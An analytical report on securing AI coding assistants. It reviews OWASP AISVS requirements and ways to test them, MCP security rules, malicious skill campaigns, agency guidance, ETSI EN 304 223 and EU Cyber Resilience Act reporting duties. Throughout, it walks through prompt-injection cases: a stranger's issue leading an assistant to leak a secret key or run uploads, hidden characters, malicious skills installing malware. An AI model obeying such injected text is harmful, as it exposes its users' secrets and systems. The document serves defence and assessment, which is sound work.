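The Stack describes the OpenSSF guide as a 16-page guide to prompts that lead assistants to produce more secure code. Based on research from early 2025, it advises against telling the model to act as a security expert. It recommends asking the assistant to find and fix problems in its own answer. Developers can also tell the assistant to prefer well-known libraries and to avoid dependencies "that may be malicious or hallucinated".

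Following this advice may well improve the repair in the bug-fixing example, but the assistant could still send the key to a stranger while writing flawless code. The guide mainly concerns generated code, so a company that adopts it still needs rules for outside text, permissions and the network. The guide also relies on instructions that no part of the harness enforces.

The two subjects overlap when a hostile issue recommends a package. For this case, OWASP's cheat sheet suggests an automatic check that blocks packages below a minimum age. An assessor can test the check by trying to install a newly published package. It should cover the age of the version as well as the package, because a rule based only on the package's age would have allowed the short-lived malicious release of LiteLLM, a well-established package.

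### Checking three requirements

An assessor could check the bug-fixing example against several requirements in the draft AISVS chapter. The wording below comes from the draft, so the assessor would first need to compare it with version 1.0.

Under requirement 9.2.2, approval requests must show the complete action "without truncation or transformation". To test this, the assessor could write an issue that leads the assistant to propose a very long command ending with an upload to an outside server, then compare the approval prompt with the command that runs. A second attempt could include invisible characters, which the cheat sheet tells developers to detect. The product fails if the prompt leaves out any part of the command. However, a prompt that shows only `npm test` would pass, even if a stranger had changed the test script.

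Requirement 9.6.6 says that an agent acting for a user needs both its own permission and the user's. This is the intersection rule that Thakker proposed, and an assessor can check it with four cases:

| Resource | Developer has access | Assistant has access | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's repository | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| The company's billing records | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Another team's build logs | No | Yes | Refuse |
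| Another team's private repository | No | No | Refuse |

The assessor can make each request through the assistant's tools, without tricking the model. The second case detects an assistant that uses the developer's login. The third detects a service that checks only the assistant's identity, which would let any developer read other teams' logs by asking the assistant.

Under requirement 9.6.5, secrets must not appear in the model's context, its standing instructions or the parameters of its tool calls. The assessor would set up a fake key and record everything the harness sends to the model and receives from it. Because the assistant may have no reason to look at the key in an ordinary run, the assessor should add a test that fails and prints all its environment settings in the error message. The product fails if the fake key appears in the recording, in plain text or in a common encoding.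 A product that uses a proxy should pass, because the test program never holds the real key.

All three requirements are at Level 2 in the draft. OWASP recommends Level 1 for all AI applications, "including internal tools and low-risk systems". A company could reasonably call its coding assistant an internal tool, assess it at Level 1 and skip all three checks. An assistant that reads public issues and can access a production key should meet at least Level 2, whoever uses it.

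### Wording that nobody can test

Requirement 9.3.3 in the draft states that the system must check tool outputs against "strict schemas and security policies" before the model uses them. Like the general rule "validate all inputs", this works well for a form that asks for a date, because a tester can specify which entries are valid, but it means little for a bug report, which can contain any text. An assessor can confirm that the report has a title, an author and a body, but a hostile report has them too.

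Beard reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the released standard includes screening of MCP tool responses for indirect prompt injection. An assessor can confirm that a filter exists, but can't judge whether it works without a performance target, so a filter that stops only older attacks could pass.

Some of this wording would be easy to improve:

| Hard to test | Easier to test |
|---|---|
| Validate all inputs | The harness labels each tool result with its source, and the label survives a summary |
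| Screen tool responses for injection | The product meets a stated limit on successful attacks, with the attacker and number of attempts specified |
| Restrict context to the minimum necessary | The assistant cannot open files outside the folders listed for the task |
| Sanitise pull requests | The harness removes or displays all text that the website hides from reviewers |

Under OWASP's draft requirement 9.6.4, ordinary software or a policy engine must make access decisions, "never" the AI model itself. This is ambiguous for Claude Code, whose default mode uses a second model to approve actions. That design might comply if "the AI model" means only the model doing the work, but it fails if the phrase means any language model. The stricter reading fits the text better, since a classifier is hard to describe as ordinary software, but OWASP could clarify the requirement with one sentence.

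### What MCP requires and what it leaves to the harness

MCP's security rules affect many products. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current specification on 28 July, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

Authorization determines whether a client, such as a coding assistant, may use a server. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) limits the authorization framework to connections over HTTP, the protocol that websites use, so the framework does not cover servers that run as local programs and communicate with the assistant directly. For those servers, the developer depends on the harness and the sandbox.

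The July version defends against mix-up attacks. Suppose an assistant uses several login services, and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker tries to make the assistant send it a temporary code from an honest service, which the attacker could then exchange for access. Under the new rules, login services should identify themselves in their replies, and clients must check that identity before using the code. An assessor can test this by sending a reply with the wrong identity. Because services are advised but not required to identify themselves, the assessor should also test a reply with no identity.

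The Model Context Protocol's security guidance also covers the confused deputy attack, in which a malicious client exploits a proxy server to gain access that the user never properly approved. Authorization checks do not help with the stranger's issue, because the assistant's access is legitimate in that case.

The November specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". An assessor can check whether the product asked for consent, but not whether the user understood. The requirement is also hard to apply to a session of several hundred tool calls. The specification calls for clear screens for reviewing actions and leaves their design to implementers.

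The July version gives servers a standard way to ask the user a question during a tool call. For example, a database service could ask for confirmation before it deletes data. But a malicious server can skip the question, so the harness still needs its own approval rules.

The November specification also says that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that clients should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But the model has to read a tool's description to use it, and the protocol does not require the client to validate that description. The harness must therefore control which servers are trusted and what a hostile description could make the assistant do.

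One change in July may help clients detect servers that alter a tool's description after approval. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of tools no longer varies between connections and now arrives in a fixed order, so a client can save a copy and compare it with the next one, as OWASP recommends. The table shows who is responsible for this and other matters.

| Matter | What the protocol provides | What the harness must decide |
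|---|---|---|
| Access to a remote server | Login rules, including a check on the login service's identity | Whether to connect to the server at all |
| Consent | A general principle, and a way for servers to ask questions | Which calls need approval and what the prompt shows |
| Tool descriptions | A consistent list of tools | Whether a changed description needs fresh approval |
| Tool calls | The tool's name in the message header, so that a company gateway can block it | Whether the content of an allowed call is safe |
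| Screens supplied by a server | Advance copies, and a sandboxed frame to display them | Whether anyone reviews the copies |

The last row comes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, which says that a client can use an advance copy of a screen to check it before anything runs. A client that skips this review can still use the feature.

Security guidance published separately from a protocol can fall behind it. The Coalition for Secure AI's draft *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is dated 8 January, but in July MCP removed the sessions that linked one message to the next. imolloy then asked the coalition, in *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, to review its advice on sessions and other subjects. Until someone updates the paper, its readers may spend time securing a feature the protocol no longer has.

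### Who checks skills, plugins and servers

Liu and colleagues found that publishing a skill required no code signing or security review. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that a publisher can impersonate a trusted brand, and that the same skill file can circulate through several registries. Copies of a malicious skill may therefore remain available elsewhere after one registry removes it.

The alliance describes one campaign in which 12 accounts published 1,184 malicious skills in a major registry. At the campaign's peak, five of the seven most-downloaded skills were malware. OWASP's advice to be suspicious of packages with few downloads can help developers avoid an obscure fake, but a high download count does not show that a skill is safe.

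Plugins can receive more checking. Some marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit, but Plugin4Shell bypassed this mechanism. JetBrains' vendor badge confirms only the publisher's identity. Users could easily think "reviewed" and "verified" mean the same thing.

Some investigation of skills happens after they are published. OWASP's *Threat Intelligence* page for the skills project lists the security teams of Anthropic and the skill registry ClawHub among its sources. Investigation at this stage can shorten an attack, but it comes too late for the first people who install a malicious skill.

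The company that connects an MCP server is responsible for most of the checking. AISVS requires a list of approved servers. A separate OWASP standard for language models contains a similar requirement from the security company Snyk, which also includes pinning each server's manifest, the file that describes it. The reliability of an approved list depends on the review behind it. A registry would help reviewers by stating what it checked, which version it examined and whether later updates go through the same process.

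### How these groups work

OWASP develops its standards in public. AISVS has four named project leaders, and anyone can propose a change through an issue or a pull request. OWASP's lists follow a similar process. For its Top 10 of MCP risks, OWASP plans to write a draft and then open it to public review. The list was still in beta when Microsoft compared its own software with it.

MCP's maintainers released the current version about eight months after the previous one, and they now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This pace is slow compared with that of coding assistants, some of which change every day, but it gives their makers time to adapt.

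Companies that make assistants have a large role in MCP. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, and Amazon contributed the protocol's extension for long-running tasks. Google and Microsoft, which also make coding assistants, build on it too. The assistant makers' role in OWASP's work is harder to measure. According to OWASP, the skills project's website lists Anthropic's deputy security chief and two NIST employees, but the list does not show who wrote which requirement.

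### The case for and against industry-led drafting

The strongest argument for leaving this work to industry is speed. While NIST's overlay for single agents was still pending, MCP's maintainers released two versions of the protocol and OWASP published its lists for agents and skills.

Industry groups also attract people with direct experience of the attacks. Aonan Guan, who co-leads the skills list, extracted credentials from three assistants on GitHub. OWASP has also started to check expert opinion against incidents. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications. That should make the ranking depend less on which risks are getting attention, although incident records also have gaps.

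The main concern is that companies can help write the rules and then grade their own products. Microsoft compared its agent governance toolkit with the draft MCP list and rated it "covered" for one kind of privilege escalation and "partial" for exposed secrets. The "partial" rating suggests some honesty, and Microsoft tells customers to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. But "covered" means only that the toolkit has a relevant feature, not that the feature has withstood an outsider's attack.

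Companies can also interpret a list to favour what they sell. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) calls an identity layer the best way to stop goal hijacking. Auth0 sells identity services, which can limit the damage from a hijacked assistant but do not prevent the hijacking. Security companies also sponsor the GenAI project. One of them is WitnessAI, whose chief executive praised OWASP's new Agent Control Standard in the announcement that introduced the sponsors. Sponsorship does not prove that a company influenced the text, but readers should know about it.

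Some evidence suggests that makers do not control the outcome. The draft AISVS chapter requires explicit human approval before an agent merges code or carries out destructive deletions, and Beard's summary of the final version also includes human approval for high-impact actions. Claude Code's default classifier would probably fail that requirement whenever it approved such an action by itself. MCP is more convenient for makers because it leaves most decisions about consent to them, but it does so for a technical reason, since a protocol governs messages between programs and cannot control what appears on a developer's screen.

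A maker could also choose whichever of two overlapping standards is easier to meet, since AISVS has a chapter on MCP and the other OWASP standard has Snyk's 17 MCP requirements. SANS, a security training organisation, has joined with OWASP's AI Exchange and others in a group called MOSAIC, which is linking the terms and controls in different standards. These links would help a buyer see what the maker's chosen standard leaves out.

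Who wrote a requirement matters less if an outsider can repeat the test. A rival company could run the four access checks above on any assistant and should get the same results as the assistant's maker. Outsiders can't check a rating of "covered" this way, so buyers should ask for the test records behind it.

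## Formal standards and law in Europe and other jurisdictions

On 4 October 2024 the German and French cyber agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published *AI Coding Assistants*, an early official text on these tools. It warns that an attacker could write malicious instructions into a package's documentation, and that those instructions might enter the model's context without the user seeing them. It also describes how an attacker can steal secret data through a link or image address that sends the data to the attacker's server. Its advice includes letting developers exclude folders from the prompt, keeping a list of permitted packages and sandboxing the development environment.

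The agencies were writing about assistants that suggest code, which they describe as offering several alternatives for the user to choose from. An injection therefore ends with the assistant suggesting a harmful command, and the main safeguard is a developer who checks it. In the bug-fixing example, the assistant may have run the command before the developer can check it. The paper comes closest to this problem in a short passage that advises limiting extensions that act on a programmer's behalf and auditing their effects. It recommends the sandbox only as protection against malicious libraries, although the same sandbox would also help against injection.

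The paper calls providers "particularly responsible" for mitigating indirect prompt injection and tells users to ask their provider what it has done. ANSSI (2024) emphasized shared internet services, which fits a period when companies worried mostly about what their developers typed into a chatbot.

### What national agencies advise now

The UK's NCSC expects the risk of prompt injection to remain. In the December 2025 blog post that calls models inherently confusable, technical director David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests that language models may be a poor fit for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection and against filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers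 usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may be visible. The post is guidance and sets no formal requirements.

In May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance, which the Australian agency issued as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this rules out the bug-fixing assistant while it can reach a production key. Many companies already use coding assistants for more sensitive work than the guidance recommends.

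Several of the recommendations are specific enough for an assessor to check:

- The system's designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.
- An agent cannot change its own privileges or write to its own logs.
- The system checks permissions at every call, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision made at start-up.
- Agents use only approved tools, in approved versions.
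- Logs record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

The last item would help investigators more than the action logs in OWASP's draft, because a record of what the assistant retrieved could lead them to the stranger's issue. That record still wouldn't show which passage influenced which command.

Other recommendations are weaker. The agencies want the model to consider how trustworthy each source is and developers to set out a clear instruction hierarchy, but both measures work only if the model follows them. The agencies also list network egress among the actions that should have a human checkpoint. For an assistant that downloads packages all day, this would produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them, unless the organisation first allows a short list of destinations.

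ASD's ACSC and its partners report that existing evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments, which makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They recommend testing at different levels of autonomy and sampling many responses to the same prompt. Until testing methods mature, they advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

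### The European standard and the UK code behind it

ETSI, one of Europe's recognised standards bodies, turned similar advice into a formal standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the text to the UK government's voluntary code of practice and to earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025, adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

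The standard has 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Provisions with "shall" are requirements, and provisions with "should" are recommendations. The following provisions matter most for coding assistants:

| Subject | What EN 304 223 provides | Difficulty in the bug-fixing example |
|---|---|---|
| External input | Developers, operators and data custodians shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs "when designing the model" | The issue arrives long after anyone designed the model, and a hostile one can look like ordinary text |
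| Attacks | Developers and operators shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | The provision sets no level of attacker or acceptable failure rate |
| Permissions | The system shall receive only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, after a risk assessment | An assessor has to decide whether the repair requires the key |
| Human oversight | Where oversight is a risk control, developers and/or operators shall verify the technical measures behind it | A maker would need evidence that people notice dangerous prompts |
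| Testing | Developers shall test systems before release, and operators shall test them before deployment | The testers choose the attacks |
| Updates | Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again | This is only a recommendation, and "major" has no definition |

The permissions provision is the most useful of these, because an assessor can list what the assistant can access and ask why it needs each item. The human oversight provision is stricter than it looks, because after Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, a maker that relies on such prompts would struggle to show that they reduce the risk much.

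Another provision of the standard requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the companies that operate the system, which must then tell their users. This closely describes prompt injection, which no maker of a coding assistant can currently resolve. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection as a risk that distinguishes AI from other software, but none of the provisions mentions it. The examples in the provision on threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data.

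ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how to implement EN 304 223, and the specification TS 104 216 covers how to assess whether a system conforms. EN 304 223 cites both as informative references, so a company can claim conformance without using either. Buyers should therefore ask which method the assessor followed. ETSI (2026) has also issued TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. It would suit products that change every week, but it isn't specific to security, and somebody still has to decide what to measure.

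### ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act's standards

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC (2026) 27090, on security threats to AI systems, which the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute lists as published on 14 October 2026. Its stated aim is to provide information that helps organisations understand those threats. It is therefore closer to guidance than to a set of requirements, and anyone issuing a certificate of "compliance with ISO/IEC 27090" would need to explain carefully what the certificate meant.

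The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A European Standard does not have this effect automatically. ETSI maps the roles in EN 304 223 to the AI Act's categories but does not present the document as a harmonised standard, so a maker cannot rely on it for legal compliance.

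A guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, described the harmonised standards as still awaiting approval. AESIA wrote it before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act and gives standards writers more time by postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

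### Which parts of an assistant the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, matters more for coding assistants than the AI Act does. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU, even free of charge. A command-line assistant or an editor that a developer installs clearly falls within this definition, wherever its maker is based.

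Cloud-hosted parts are harder to classify. The Act treats remote data processing as part of the product if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Cloud services that stand alone generally come under a different law, the NIS2 Directive on the security of networks and information systems. Applied to coding assistants, these rules give the following results:

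| Component | Probable treatment | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Installed assistant | A product | Little |
| Model on servers run by the assistant's own maker | Part of the product, since the assistant cannot work without it | How far the maker's duties reach into the training of the model |
| Another company's model, reached over the internet | Outside the product, because the maker did not design it | Whether it is a "component" that the maker has to check |
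| Assistant that runs entirely in a web browser | A service, probably under NIS2 | What happens when an installed assistant can hand work to it |
| MCP server that a company sells as a package | A separate product | Who is responsible once the assistant connects to it |
| Free MCP server from a volunteer | Usually exempt, because the Act excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity | Where commercial activity begins |
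| Skill consisting only of written instructions | Unclear, because the Act defines software as computer code | Whether English text that directs an assistant is "code" |

Two assistants with almost identical features can therefore have different legal boundaries. Claude Code and Codex normally use their makers' own models, so each product probably includes the model's servers. A company that builds only the harness and rents the model could argue that the model is not part of its product. It would remain responsible for the harness, and its risk assessment should still cover the model's weaknesses, because they affect what the harness has to prevent.

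The publisher of a skill, a text file of instructions for an assistant, might not be supplying software in the Act's sense, even though the ClawHavoc campaign showed that such a file can make an assistant install malware. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on its scope, in particular on remote data processing and open-source software, and it would be useful for that guidance to address instruction files too.

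### Essential requirements and conformity assessment

The essential requirements are in the Act's first annex. They begin with a cybersecurity risk assessment, which has to consider both the intended purpose and any reasonably foreseeable use. Reading strangers' issues is plainly foreseeable for a coding assistant, and so is connecting it to an MCP server. Depending on the risks, the maker then has to meet requirements that include:

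- **No known exploitable vulnerabilities at release.** This is simple for a faulty allowlist and very awkward for a model that will follow some hostile text.
- **A secure default configuration.** A regulator could ask why an assistant that reads public content has its sandbox switched off by default.
- **Protection of commands, programs and configuration** from changes the user has not authorised. This ought to cover a stranger's text that ends up in AGENTS.md.
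- **A limited attack surface, and measures that reduce the impact of an incident.** Egress limits and short-lived credentials are obvious candidates.
- **Records of relevant internal activity**, with a way for the user to opt out.

A maker must also keep a list of the product's components, covering at least the top-level dependencies, and publish information about a vulnerability once a fix is available. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. Silent repairs such as the one in Claude Code 2.1.179 would be hard to defend under this rule once the other affected makers had been given time. A list of top-level dependencies alone might not have revealed the changes that Corelight found.

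Most makers could assess their own conformity with the Act. It requires stricter procedures for "important" and "critical" products, and its lists of these include browsers, operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines or containers. Coding assistants are not on the lists, even if they contain a browser or a sandbox, because classification depends on a product's core function. The maker of a coding assistant can therefore prepare the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark without an outside laboratory. A regulator can later demand the documentation, but the Act doesn't require an independent tester to attack the product before it goes on sale.

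The regulation, as adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that carry out outside assessments |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Essential requirements, conformity assessment and everything else |

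The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, so it applies to assistants in use today. The essential requirements apply to an older product only if its maker substantially modifies it after December 2027. Software that gains new abilities every month probably won't stay exempt for long. Breaches of the essential requirements or the reporting duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

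### Whether a successful injection has to be reported

Article 14 of the Act requires a manufacturer to report an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

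If the stranger's issue makes the assistant post the secret key in a public pull request, and the stranger then uses the key, a malicious actor has acted without the system owner's permission. A log showing the sequence would give the maker reliable evidence of this. It is unclear whether there was a vulnerability "in the product".

The definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow hostile text is a susceptibility. On this reading, the maker has to report the theft. A maker could answer that the same reading would make every current assistant unlawful to sell from December 2027, because each would have a known exploitable vulnerability at release. Legislators probably didn't intend that. But the requirement to release products without such vulnerabilities applies on the basis of the risk assessment,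 so a regulator could accept a well-contained weakness at release and still expect a report when someone gets past the containment.

The test suggested earlier for a vulnerability, whether a stated limit was broken, would settle some cases but not this one, because the assistant had permission both to read the key and to open the pull request.

The Act provides another route through "severe incidents" that affect a product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions, or if it leads to malicious code running on a user's systems. The key theft seems to fit the first criterion, and an injection that installs malware fits the second. But a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) describes these incidents as ones that affect the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as an attacker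 adding malicious code to an official update. If regulators follow the recital closely, a theft on one customer's machine would fall outside this route as well.

| Case | Report required? |
|---|---|
| A researcher demonstrates an injection on their own copy | No, though the maker may report voluntarily |
| A criminal uses a flaw like the one in Cursor's allowlist to run code | Yes, because a specific control failed |
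| A criminal exploits a flaw like Plugin4Shell against a real user | Yes |
| A hostile issue leaks a key through actions the assistant had permission to take | Unsettled |
| A developer pastes a malicious prompt from a stranger | Unsettled, with a weaker case for reporting |
| The assistant deletes a database without any attacker | Not as an exploited vulnerability; possibly as a severe incident |

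The deadlines also fit prompt injection poorly. The 14-day period for the final report begins when a corrective or mitigating measure is available. For a faulty allowlist, that is the day of the patch. For an injection, the maker might add a training example or a filter that blocks one phrasing, and could call this a mitigating measure even though a reworded attack would still work. The text doesn't specify whether a reworded attack the following week is a new vulnerability or the same one. If each successful attack needed its own report, ENISA could receive thousands of notices about one weakness, but a single report covering them all would give ENISA almost no information.

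A maker that learns that a real user was the victim of a theft would be wise to send the early warning first and settle the classification later. Many thefts will never trigger this duty, because it begins only when the maker becomes aware of the theft, and the logs may exist only on the developer's machine. The victim may have separate duties, for example under NIS2 if it runs an essential service, or under data protection law if a stolen key opened a database of personal information.

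### Why the AI Act mostly does not apply

Article 15 of the AI Act contains a cybersecurity duty that would suit coding assistants well, but it applies only to high-risk systems. These must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and needs outside assessment. It is also high-risk if it serves one of a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Writing software is not on the list, regardless of how much damage the software could do.

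Some uses could make a coding assistant high-risk. If a company used an assistant's records to evaluate its developers' performance, that use might fall within the high-risk category for employment. An assistant might also be high-risk if a company made it part of the safety controls of a power network, and by changing the assistant's intended purpose the company could take over the legal duties of a provider. Simply using an assistant to write code for a medical device does not make the assistant high-risk, because the finished device has its own assessment.

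Since August 2025, the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to the developers of the models inside these assistants. With some exemptions for open models, all such developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on the model, including its intended tasks, its input formats and how to integrate it. The required information doesn't include the model's resistance to injected instructions, which is what the maker of a harness most needs to know.

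Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure. "Systemic" refers to harm on the scale of the EU as a whole, so one stolen key would not qualify, though a worm spreading through thousands of repositories might. The protection duty mainly covers theft or unauthorised release of the model, and securing the model's weights does not prevent it from sending a customer's key to an outsider.

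### Who answers for the combination

Suppose one company trains the model, another makes the harness, a volunteer publishes an MCP server, and a bank connects all three to its code. The assistant then reads a malicious issue through the server and leaks the bank's key.

| Party | Main duties | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Act duties for general-purpose models; EN 304 223 if it chooses to follow it | It disclosed that the model can follow injected text |
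| Assistant maker | Cyber Resilience Act duties for the product, including checks on components | The bank added the server and granted the access |
| Tool author | None under the Cyber Resilience Act if the work is non-commercial; a manufacturer's duties if it is a commercial product | The server delivered the issue exactly as written |
| Bank | Sector rules, NIS2 or data protection law; its own risk assessment | It followed the maker's documentation and could not inspect the model |

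Each defence could be true. EN 304 223 does not resolve the problem, because the model's developer and the assistant's maker both count as "Developers", the bank is a "System Operator", and many provisions apply to "Developers and System Operators". The standard requires operators to test a system before they deploy it, with the developers' support, but in practice the bank would depend on the other companies to fix any fault it found in the harness or the model.

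Among national agencies, ANSSI and BSI hold providers particularly responsible for injection, while ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies. These positions are compatible if each party is responsible for the parts it controls, but that can leave no one responsible for how those parts interact.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives the best argument for holding a coding assistant's maker responsible, because it requires a risk assessment that covers foreseeable uses. Makers advertise connections to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, so an assessment that ignored them would miss a foreseeable use. The maker cannot test every server, but it can design the harness on the assumption that some will send hostile text. The maker would be harder to blame if a customer had switched off the sandbox against clear advice.

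The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property or data used for professional purposes, so the bank would have to seek compensation under its contracts or national liability law. A contract with the assistant's maker could require notice of successful injections, retesting after major updates and a named party to assess the full configuration. The contract would not bind the volunteer who wrote the server, and it would give the bank no claim against the model's developer unless that company also signed.
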